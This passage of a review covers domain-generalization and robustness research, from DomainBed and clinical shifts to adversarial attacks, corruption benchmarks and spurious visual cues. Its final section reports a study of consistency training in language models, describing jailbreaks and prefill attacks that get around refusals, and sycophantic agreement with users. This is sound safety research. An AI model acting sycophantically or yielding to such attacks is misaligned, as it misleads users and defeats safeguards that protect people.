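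Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubted that these were the right datasets. They pointed out that someone who wants to classify cartoons would collect and label some. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving data from different cities as more realistic tests.

### The position in 2026

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, made a similar comparison for models that combine several signals, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialized methods on six datasets, choosing all settings with data from the training environments. Much as in the 2020 comparison, they found that specialized methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM and that none is best throughout.

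The table shows average accuracies, in per cent, for ERM and two of the specialized methods. MOOSA gives the network extra tasks during training, such as reconstructing one signal from another. MBCD drops signals at random and makes the network learn from a running average of its own earlier versions. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained on data from the test environment, to indicate what is achievable. The results for actions use video and sound.

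| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions of humans, animals and cartoon figures | 68.9 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults under four operating conditions | 69.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 75.2 |

"Marginal" fairly describes the gain on sentiment but not the eight-point gain on motor faults. MOOSA and two other methods also had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons that Dong and colleagues tabulate for these tasks. One of the other two, JAT, enforces invariance directly by training features from which a second network cannot identify the environment. It beat ERM by 0.5 to 4.1 points. The evidence for specialized methods is therefore somewhat better than in DomainBed. However, a good result on one task was not a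 reliable guide to choosing a method for another, since MBCD was the best for kitchens and the worst for motors.

The gap between these methods and the last column is a bigger concern. With one particular operating condition hidden, ERM diagnosed 42.3% of the motor faults correctly and the best method 51.1%, but a model trained on that condition reached 99.8%. The signals therefore contain the information needed for a diagnosis, but none of the nine methods learned how to use it from the other three conditions.

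### Hospitals

Tests with patients' data followed soon after DomainBed. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared eight methods on two tasks in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. The first task was to use data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. The records covered 30,680 patients from across the United States, with three regions used for training and the South for testing. The second task was to recognize diseases in chest X-rays, with two American collections used for training, a third for choosing settings, and one from outside the United States for testing.

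They measured performance by the *AUROC*, which for the first task is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ERM trained on the other regions scored 0.879 in the South, while a model trained on patients from the South scored 0.852. The South was therefore hardly a new environment for this prediction, even though its demographics had looked the most distinctive of any region's.

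Enforcing invariance was harmful in this case. Several of the methods use an invariance penalty, as IRM does. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues varied the penalty's weight and got the best results in the South with values so small that the methods were practically the same as ERM. Large weights made the predictions significantly worse. Discarding information whose relation to the outcome varies between the training regions reduces accuracy, and the test region had no harmful shift that would have made this worthwhile.

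The X-rays did involve a real shift. A model trained on the test collection had an average AUROC of 0.894 over eight diagnoses, compared with 0.862 for ERM trained on other collections. None of the other methods did better than ERM, and the weakest scored 0.794. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but ERM's results varied so much between repetitions that it is unclear whether CORAL was better.

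To test a stronger shift, the researchers added a misleading variable to the intensive-care records, a copy of the outcome that was wrong in 0%, 10% and 20% of cases in the three training regions but in 90% in the South. ERM relied on the copy, and its AUROC fell to 0.305, far worse than guessing. The best of the other methods reached 0.400, far below the score of about 0.88 without the added variable. When the copy was wrong in 40% to 60% of training cases, it was of little use to any method, and ERM scored 0.865.

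Choosing the settings on different data helped much more than changing the method. The researchers held out a group of patients for whom the copy was wrong half the time. Choosing settings on this group raised ERM's score in the South from 0.305 to 0.678 and IRM's from 0.347 to 0.733. A user can do the same only with data from an environment in which the misleading variable already no longer helps predict the outcome. In a related experiment, the researchers added noise to patients' recorded weight so that it depended on the outcome. Increasing the differences between the training regions also helped, raising ERM's AUROC from 0.388 to 0.556.

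A third experiment reversed a relation between gender and death that exists in many medical datasets. The researchers removed patients so that death was much more common among men in the training regions (in the Midwest, 80% against 5% for women) but more common among women in the South (50% against 10% for men). ERM scored 0.766 without the patient's gender as an input and 0.652 with it. IRM, which should learn to disregard such a variable, scored 0.648 with it.

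### Personal records and causal features

Much of the theory recommends predicting a target from its causal parents. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this advice on 16 prediction tasks about people, including income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. Each dataset has several environments, which in the diabetes data are groups of people who identify as different races.

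Using published research, they labelled an input *causal* if it almost certainly affects the target and the reverse is hard to argue for. A larger *arguably causal* set also includes inputs for which the direction is uncertain or runs both ways. When the target was diabetes, they labelled education, former smoking, sex and marital status as causal. They labelled obesity, diet and exercise as arguably causal, since people often change their habits after a diagnosis. They treated high blood pressure and heart disease as effects of diabetes.

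In all 16 tasks, models with all the inputs were the most accurate, within the margin of error, both in the training environments and in new ones. With only the causal inputs, accuracy usually fell at least as much in the new environment as it did with all inputs. Adding effects of the target to the causal inputs improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had such effects. In the eight tasks with enough training environments for IRM and four related methods, none of the five methods did better than ordinary models with the arguably causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt report results for invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it identified any parents of the target in only one.

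The comparison gave the causal models only 4 of 25 inputs for predicting diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for predicting death in hospital. A person's sex, education, marital status and past smoking reveal little about whether they have diabetes, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common answer. Such models are stable for the same reason as the constant predictions in the causal chambers.

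Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theorems, but they doubt that data like theirs meet the assumptions that all the parents are included and that interventions may be arbitrarily large. They also offer a reason why using every input works. If environments differ only in how often each combination of inputs occurs, the best classifier in one is the best in all the others, so a user should approximate it with every input available.

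In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied by examining the three datasets on which the causal models had done especially badly. Many of the inputs that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, were among those whose relation to the target changed most between environments. For many non-causal inputs, that relation hardly changed. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or unrecorded factors influenced both the inputs and the target, so the experiment did not meet the conditions under which causal prediction should work.

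Nastl and Hardt themselves raise a third possibility, that a causal effect may differ from place to place. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. In such cases the target's equation changes between environments, so the causal model would not be invariant even with correct labels and complete records.

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which a causal model does win. They generate the target as

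$$y=ax+s\,b^\top r+\text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal input, $r$ is a list of inputs that they call non-causal, and $s$ is 1 in training. If $s$ is still 1 in the test, the model with all inputs predicts better. If $s$ changes to −1, the model with only $x$ does. Suppose that the noise and the combined contribution of $r$ each have variance 1. The full model then has a risk of 1 without the change and 5 with it, while the model with only $x$ has a risk of 2 in both cases. But $r$ appears in the equation that produces $y$, so by the usual definition its entries are parents of the target too. The simulation therefore supports leaving out unstable inputs, whether or not they are causal.

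Another of Nastl and Hardt's checks fits this interpretation. For each task, they drew 500 random subsets of the inputs, ignoring the causal labels. Except for a few subsets in one task, none did significantly better than the full set in the new environment. This suggests that most of these environments contain no shift strong enough to make leaving out inputs worthwhile. Wrong causal labels alone would not explain the result, though random draws could miss a good subset when there are many inputs.

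The exception was the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. The successful subsets all lacked the input that records the skill being tested, such as rounding. This skill almost certainly influences the answer, so a user selecting inputs by causal label would have kept this one, but a method that looks for instability might have removed it.

### Are the tests too mild?

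Defenders of invariance methods argue that tests like these rarely contain the kind of shift the methods are designed for. The coloured digits show how large such a shift has to be. Suppose that shape identifies the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, and colour 85% of the time in training. If colour's accuracy drops to 80% in the hidden environment, a classifier that uses only colour still beats one that uses only shape. The shape classifier does better only if colour's accuracy falls below 75%. In a benchmark where colour's accuracy ranges from 80% to 90%, the colour classifier would therefore win every test, although it would fail badly if the link between colour and label were reversed.

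Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on misleading features. They use these conditions to interpret *accuracy on the line*, the pattern in which models with higher accuracy on a benchmark's training distribution usually also have higher accuracy in the new environment. If misleading features raised accuracy in training and reduced it in the test, this pattern should disappear. They found it in most of the leading benchmarks and conclude that these are unsuitable for measuring robustness to misleading correlations. They list the few suitable ones and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build more.

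This is a good reason not to treat DomainBed or the 16 tabular tasks as a refutation of invariance methods, but it is not evidence that the methods work. In the clinical experiments, which did contain reversals, the methods improved only slightly on ERM and still did far worse than a model without the misleading variable. How often harmful shifts occur also matters to a user. If most new hospitals resemble the old ones as closely as the South resembled the other regions, ERM is the better choice for most of them. A benchmark made up only of reversals would help researchers compare methods under reversal, but it would not help a hospital estimate how likely a reversal is.

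Harmful shifts may be more common than averages suggest. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. Such groups sometimes make up more than half of a test set, according to the abstract. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives an example from chest X-rays, in which models with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity.

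A search for examples that reverse a pattern is likely to find some by chance, so the size of a group alone is weak evidence. It is more convincing that the examples in a group share something a doctor would recognize. Even then, a reversal does not prove that models used a misleading shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy after a shift move in opposite directions.

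### When pretraining includes the hidden environment

In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also objected to a trend of assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. Large models score well on many tests of domain generalization, but their training data may include images from the environment that the test is supposed to hold out.

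The problem already existed on a small scale in DomainBed, whose larger networks were pretrained on other photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the task does not address pretraining, which can leak information about the test environment into training.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect for CLIP, the image-and-text model from the experiments on test-time adaptation. CLIP is good at recognizing objects in sketches, paintings and clip art, and many researchers took this as a sign that it generalizes beyond photographs. Earlier work had removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP trained on the rest still did well. But that procedure keeps a sketch of a dog in the training set if the test set contains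 only sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that at least 11 million stylized images remained in the filtered training set.

They trained a classifier to separate photographs from stylized images and used it to select 57 million images, almost all photographs, from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They then trained CLIP models from scratch on this set and on other sets of the same size. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets, since some sets meant to contain drawings included photographs. The table shows accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

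| Training set of 57 million images | Photographs | Stylized images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by stylized images | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained only on photographs was slightly more accurate on photographs than the model trained on a random sample, but only about 0.4 times as accurate on most stylized tests. That ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Training on more photographs reduced the number of stylized images a model needed to reach a given accuracy on stylized tests. But a small number of stylized images helped more than a much larger number of additional photographs, which supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's remark about simply labelling some cartoons.

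CLIP's accuracy on sketches is weak evidence that the model will also cope with a change absent from its training data, because that data included sketches. This matters when people cite the result as evidence of such robustness, but not to someone who only wants to classify sketches.

One apparent solution is to test on data that did not exist when the model was trained. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested 13 forecasting methods, including six pretrained models, on values from January 1, 2026 onwards, after every model had been released. The series came from five sources: Wikipedia page visits, weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates. They split the Wikipedia data into daily, weekly and monthly series, which made seven groups in total.

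A pretrained model was the best method in five groups. For electricity, a classical method called Theta ranked first, though not significantly ahead of the leading pretrained models. For exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from repeating past values. The largest advantage was on weekly visits to Wikipedia, where Google's TimesFM-3 had an error 28% lower than the best classical method. According to its developers, TimesFM was trained mostly on earlier Wikipedia visits. The model could not have memorized the test data, but it had been trained on many series of the same kind.

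Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM models with Amazon's Chronos models on identical series to separate the effect of familiarity from the difficulty of the series. In a ranking of all six pretrained models, the TimesFM models were on average 0.53 places ahead on Wikipedia data but only 0.09 places ahead elsewhere. The difference is statistically clear but small, and it is based on a single source with a matching training set.

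Familiarity of this kind explains only part of the 28%. On the same weekly series, Chronos-2's error was 26% lower than that of the best classical method, and the error of a small neural network trained only on the series in question was 20% lower. Unless Chronos also learned from a large amount of Wikipedia data, most of the advantage must come from something else. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's recommendation applies whatever the exact share. They consider a later test period necessary but not sufficient, and propose holding out whole domains as well. That is possible only if developers disclose their training data, and several developers of the models in this comparison have done so only in summary.

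## Benchmarks that hold out a type of manipulation

In some benchmarks, researchers choose how the test data differ from the training data, rather than accepting whatever differences come with a held-out hospital or data source. They train a model on some types of manipulation, such as added noise, and test it on others, such as blur. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with vertically and horizontally shifted digits. Such benchmarks directly test robustness to new types of manipulation, provided that the types in the test are unlike those in training.

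### Distorted photographs and unforeseen attacks

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained copies of ResNet-50 on one type of image distortion each and tested them on the others. On these other distortions, the copies were slightly more accurate than a network trained on ordinary colour photographs in a few cases and less accurate in others. The clearest failure involved two types of noise that people see as fairly similar. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on one of them had close to chance accuracy on the other. Training on uniform noise together with a second distortion did not generally improve accuracy on the rest.

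These distortions were random, whereas an attacker searches for the distortion most likely to make a particular classifier fail. The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which generates such attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the attacked images correctly. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types against models trained this way. They concluded that judging whether protection carries over to a new type of attack requires testing a wide range of strengths. A model may withstand a weak version of a new attack but fail against a stronger one.

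ImageNet-UA, the benchmark that Kang and colleagues built to test defences against unforeseen attacks, averages a model's scores over six attacks that the defender must not use in training, including warping and artificial fog and snow. It uses six strengths of each attack. A score of 100 means that a model does as well against an attack as models trained against that attack.

An undefended model scored 14.0 on the unforeseen attacks. The most common defence is to train a model against attacks that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. A model trained this way at a moderate strength scored 42.3. At four times that strength, the score against the training attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the score on the unforeseen attacks fell to 37.5. A researcher who tested only the training attack would therefore have chosen the model that was less robust to unforeseen ones. The best model trained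 against a single attack scored 50.7, and its training attack limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Training against both attacks took twice the computation and raised the score only to 50.9.

An expanded version from 2023, by Kang and a larger team, has 19 attacks. Eight of them determine the score, and developers may use the other eleven to tune their defences. Each attack has adjustable parameters, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, and a search looks for values that make the classifier err. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The "pixel attack" is the familiar one that changes each pixel by a limited amount.

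| Model | Clean images | Pixel attack | Average over eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained against the pixel attack | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-base, trained against the pixel attack | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

These are plain accuracies, so they are not comparable with the scores from 2019. ConvNeXt-V2 has no resistance to the pixel attack, but under the unforeseen attacks it classifies images correctly almost twice as often as the defended ResNet-50. Larger networks with better pretraining have thus improved robustness to attacks they were not trained to resist, though the best model still misclassified more than 70% of the attacked images.

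The average also hides large differences between types. A ConvNeXt model trained against the pixel attack correctly classified 47.9% of images with an adversarial wood-grain pattern but only 2.5% of those with coloured polygons, so an attacker who can choose the type would use the polygons.

### Measuring how new a corruption is

Artificial snow is clearly new to a defence trained only on small pixel changes. Novelty is harder to judge when training already includes many image transformations, as modern data augmentation does. Researchers who test on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially distorted images, usually exclude its 15 corruptions from their training augmentations. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) shows that excluding them is not enough to make the test corruptions new to the model.

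They first tested several small image classifiers on motion blur, which none of the classifiers had trained on. Networks trained with geometric transformations, such as shifts, did much better than a network trained on clean images, but networks trained with colour changes did not. The training procedure overlaid several transformed copies of each image, and an overlay of slightly shifted copies looks like blur.

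To measure this kind of similarity, Mintun and colleagues take a network trained with only default augmentation and use its last hidden layer, $h$, as a set of features. For a transformation $t$, they compute how far it moves the features on average over a sample of images:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big].$$

Two transformations are similar if they move the features by similar amounts in similar directions. A training procedure produces many random transformations, and its distance from a corruption is that of the closest one:

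$$d=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a sample of 100,000 training transformations, and $c$ stands for random versions of the corruption.

Mintun and colleagues compare a test corruption with the closest training transformation rather than the average one, because the distance to the average can grow while the error stays low. They trained on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image, and then tested on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the training mixture fell, the distance to the average grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the noise had almost disappeared. They expect that networks can memorize rare training examples, so a few similar ones are enough.

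They then made 512 training procedures from every possible combination of nine basic transformations, and compared each procedure's distance from a corruption with the error of a network trained that way. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Changes in brightness were one of the three exceptions.

Some similarities between training augmentations and test corruptions are hard to guess from their names. Patch Gaussian, a method that adds noise to square patches of the training images, is close to a corruption called glass blur, which shuffles pixels at random and so resembles noise. A researcher who removed only the noise corruptions from the test would have left in glass blur, despite its similarity to the training augmentation.

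### A test set chosen to be dissimilar

If augmentation helps mainly because it resembles the test corruptions, its benefit should shrink on corruptions it does not resemble. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to ImageNet-C by their measure. They adjusted the difficulty so that a network trained with default augmentation makes about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. They also fixed the selection method before seeing how other training methods performed.

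The table shows error rates in per cent. AutoAugment uses a learned combination of standard image changes, AugMix blends several randomly transformed copies of an image, and DeepAugment distorts an image's representation inside a network.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar set | Improvement over default, ImageNet-C | Improvement over default, dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
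| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar set AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. These models' errors ranged from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher on the dissimilar set than on ImageNet-C, so the dissimilar set is not simply harder.

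The results still depend heavily on which corruptions are chosen. Without two of the ten, a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for default augmentation. The strongest method in the table reduced the error by 31 points on one corruption and by about 2 on another, so its average over the ten types is weak evidence of how it would perform on a new one.

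The broader methods kept more of their advantage, probably because a wider variety of transformations is more likely to include one similar to a new corruption. Adding many dissimilar transformations did little harm as long as a similar one was included. A user who doesn't know which corruptions to expect therefore has good reason to train on a wide variety of transformations.

### What happens to a public list

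Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruptions to a test set. By this analogy, ImageNet-C is a test set with only 15 examples, in four groups. Researchers normally tune a method on one set and report results on another. ImageNet-C has separate corruptions for tuning, but they are similar to the test corruptions.

A fixed public list of "unseen" changes eventually stops measuring robustness to unseen changes, because researchers keep and improve the methods that do well on it. After a few years, the remaining methods suit the list, even if nobody has trained on the corruptions in it. ImageNet-UA has eleven separate attacks for tuning, but its eight scored attacks are also public, so the separation only delays the problem.

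*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still takes its out-of-distribution test from the twelve families of distortion that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018. The choice makes sense for a paper that compares the mistakes of people and networks, because the collection includes about 83,000 human responses to the same images. But whether a distortion is out of distribution depends on what a network was trained on, and some of the networks in the comparison were trained on these same distortions, as the paper acknowledges.

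### A bound on the damage from unforeseen attacks

Similarity predicts error but guarantees nothing. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, derive a guarantee for attacks. They describe an attack by the set of altered images it can produce from an image $x$. The defender trains against a set $S(x)$, while the attacker can use a larger set $T(x)$ that contains all of $S(x)$ and more. The central quantity is the *variation* of the network's features $h$, which is how far apart an attacker can push them:

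$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|.$$

Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the expected losses when the attacker picks the most harmful image from each set. Then

$$L_T-L_S\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where $\sigma$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The proof is short. $T(x)$ contains both the original image and the most harmful one, so on average their features differ by at most the variation. The two constants turn this into a limit on the difference in loss. The loss on the original image is in turn no higher than $L_S$, because $S(x)$ contains the original image too.

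The defender cannot compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$, so Dai and colleagues assume that features with little variation over $S$ also have little variation over $T$. They prove this for a class of linear features when both sets limit the size of pixel changes in one of the standard ways. The assumption fails if the training attack leaves a direction untouched. For example, if $S$ changes only the first of two inputs and $T$ changes both, a feature equal to the second input has no variation over $S$ but may vary widely over $T$. Kostin and colleagues met the same obstacle with shifts in new directions.

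Based on this bound, Dai and colleagues add a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty is the largest distance between the features of any two images in $S(x)$, multiplied by a weight. The table shows the accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, without and with the penalty. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the test, including larger pixel changes, slight warping and recolouring. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

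| Dataset and limit on the training attack | Clean images | Training attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, overall change | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, change per pixel | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| ImageNette, change per pixel | 80.6% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 50.8% | 25.7% → 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, change per pixel | 54.9% → 49.0% | 22.7% → 25.0% | 2.4% → 3.5% |

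Accuracy against the training attack hardly changed, so a conventional test would not have shown the improvement. The gain on CIFAR-10 is large in relative terms, but an attacker who is free to choose the attack still succeeds on at least 87% of the images, and in one case the penalty lowered accuracy on clean images by ten points. The penalty achieved little on CIFAR-100. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that their assumption may not hold for neural networks. The assumption looked plausible for pixel attacks, though. In 315 saved versions of the network, the variation over the larger set never exceeded a fairly small multiple of the variation over the training set.

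### Which training choices help

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapts each of 40 pretrained networks to six small image datasets, using every combination of two kinds of adversarial training and three adaptation schedules. It tests the resulting 1,440 models on 23 types of perturbation. Twelve are attacks, which combine four attack methods with three limits on the size of the change. The other eleven are common corruptions such as blur, snow and compression.

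Some of these types also appear in training. Every model was trained against attacks with a limit on the change per pixel, and four of the twelve test attacks have the same limit. The other eight also make small pixel changes, but the size of those changes is measured differently. The common corruptions are the best test of robustness to a new type.

The strongest combination was a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, with supervised pretraining on a large version of ImageNet. Its average accuracy was 66% over all datasets and test conditions, including clean images. Several choices helped:

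- Larger networks did better. The best small network averaged 53%.
- Adapting the whole network for 50 passes through the data was far better than using five passes or adapting only the last layer.
- With those cheaper schedules, networks that had already gone through adversarial pretraining did best.
- A loss called TRADES usually beat standard adversarial training. It penalizes errors on the clean image and differences between the predictions for the clean and the attacked image.

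Models that did well under one test condition also tended to do well under the others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8. This is not necessarily more hopeful than the ImageNet-UA results, where better protection against the familiar attack eventually reduced protection against others. That reversal appeared when Kang and colleagues increased the training strength, which is the same for every model in the 2025 study. The correlation could also be high even if every model lost a lot of accuracy on a new type of manipulation, as long as the losses were about equal.

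### New strengths of a familiar attack

A defence can fail when only the strength of the attack changes. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) trains separate networks against pixel attacks of different strengths and tests each at every strength. It also proposes a single network that takes the attack strength as an extra input and adjusts its internal features to suit. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. At strength 8, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

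| Network | No attack | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without attacks | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained at strength 2 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| Trained at strength 8 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| Single network, given the true strength | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |
| Single network, always given strength 8 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 |

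The fourth row is the best case, because the network is told the attack's strength, which a defender would not normally know. The last row is more realistic and still compares well with training at strength 8. If the network always receives a strength of zero, its accuracy against the strongest attack drops to 11.7%. Hou and Liu leave inferring the strength from the input to future work.

They also report tests at unseen strengths, where the single network beat all the separately trained ones. At strength 7, for example, it was right on 51.4% of images, compared with 48.7% for the best alternative. But the unseen strengths were 3, 5, 6 and 7, which all lie between strengths used in its training, so the experiment does not test an attack stronger than any in training. This is the easiest kind of novelty, like a digit rotated by 30 degrees when training included 15 and 45. The results were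 less consistent on other data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a wider version of the single network reached 21.8% at strength 8, while a network trained for that strength reached 39.6%.

### Misleading cues in questions about pictures

Attacks and corruptions change how an image looks without adding anything meaningful to it, but a manipulation can also add a misleading object. An open umbrella, for instance, suggests rain even if the sun is visibly shining. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 types of such cues to test models that answer questions about images.

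They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these down to 194 errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain. For each error, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the cue only if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This check is valuable because it changes the suspected cause and measures the effect, instead of relying on someone's explanation of the error.

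The 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, answered at most 37.9% of the original questions correctly, while random guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. The low scores are partly due to selection, since the benchmark consists of questions that a strong model had already failed.

The more informative experiment split the cues by type, using 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

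| Training data | Questions with held-out types of cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions with cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on ordinary questions did not help, so the improvement does not come from practice with the question format. Yang, Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene, and that shortcuts normally contribute to its accuracy. The model may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is usually wrong in this benchmark, whatever the type of cue, but usually right in ordinary questions. This would also explain the loss of 14 points. Testing the trained model on the generated images without the cues would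 help decide between these explanations.

Here too, most held-out cues probably closely resemble a cue in the training set. About 70% of the cues belong to just two of six broad categories: objects that often occur together, and a visually dominant object that draws attention away from the relevant one. Holding out a whole category would be a stricter test.

### Protection that carries over, or backfires, in language models

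Language models also respond differently to the same request depending on the surrounding context. *Consistency training* teaches a model to treat a request with misleading context as it would treat the plain request. This enforces invariance between two known versions of an input. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also protects the model against other kinds of context, using several threats and four training methods. One method works on the model's outputs and the other three on its internal activations.

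The main comparison covers four threats. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal of harmful requests. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's response. Frustration is language resembling distress after a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers. The table shows results for Gemma-3-27B, and lower numbers are better throughout.

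| Training threat and method | Sycophancy, relative to the original model | Jailbreak success rate | Frustration score | Extra compliance due to prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy, internal activations | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks, outputs | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration, outputs | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, even though the training data contained no examples of sycophancy. Training against frustration worked for frustration but raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that protection carries over when two threats require the same correction and backfires when they require opposite ones. A model that learns to stay calm and keep helping under pressure responds well to an impatient user, but it should refuse a dangerous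 request.

This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for everything in the table. Training against jailbreaks left this model's jailbreak success rate essentially unchanged, so the training's benefit against the other threats probably does not come from a general resistance to jailbreaks. The prefill column measures how much the attack *adds* to compliance, and a model that already complies with more harmful requests has less room for an increase. This may partly explain why the frustration-trained model appears to improve in that column.

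New examples of a familiar threat were easier to handle. A model given many biographical facts about a person may begin to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma on facts about one historical figure and tested it on 43 other real and fictional characters. Two of the four methods eliminated the effect for all 43, although one of the two made the model's behaviour worse when the character was harmless.

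The comparison between threats covers one model and only three combinations of threat and method. The sycophancy row uses a different method from the other two, so its effect on frustration may come from the method rather than the threat. Other results in the paper support this explanation, since all three methods that work on internal activations increased severe frustration even when used to train against it directly.
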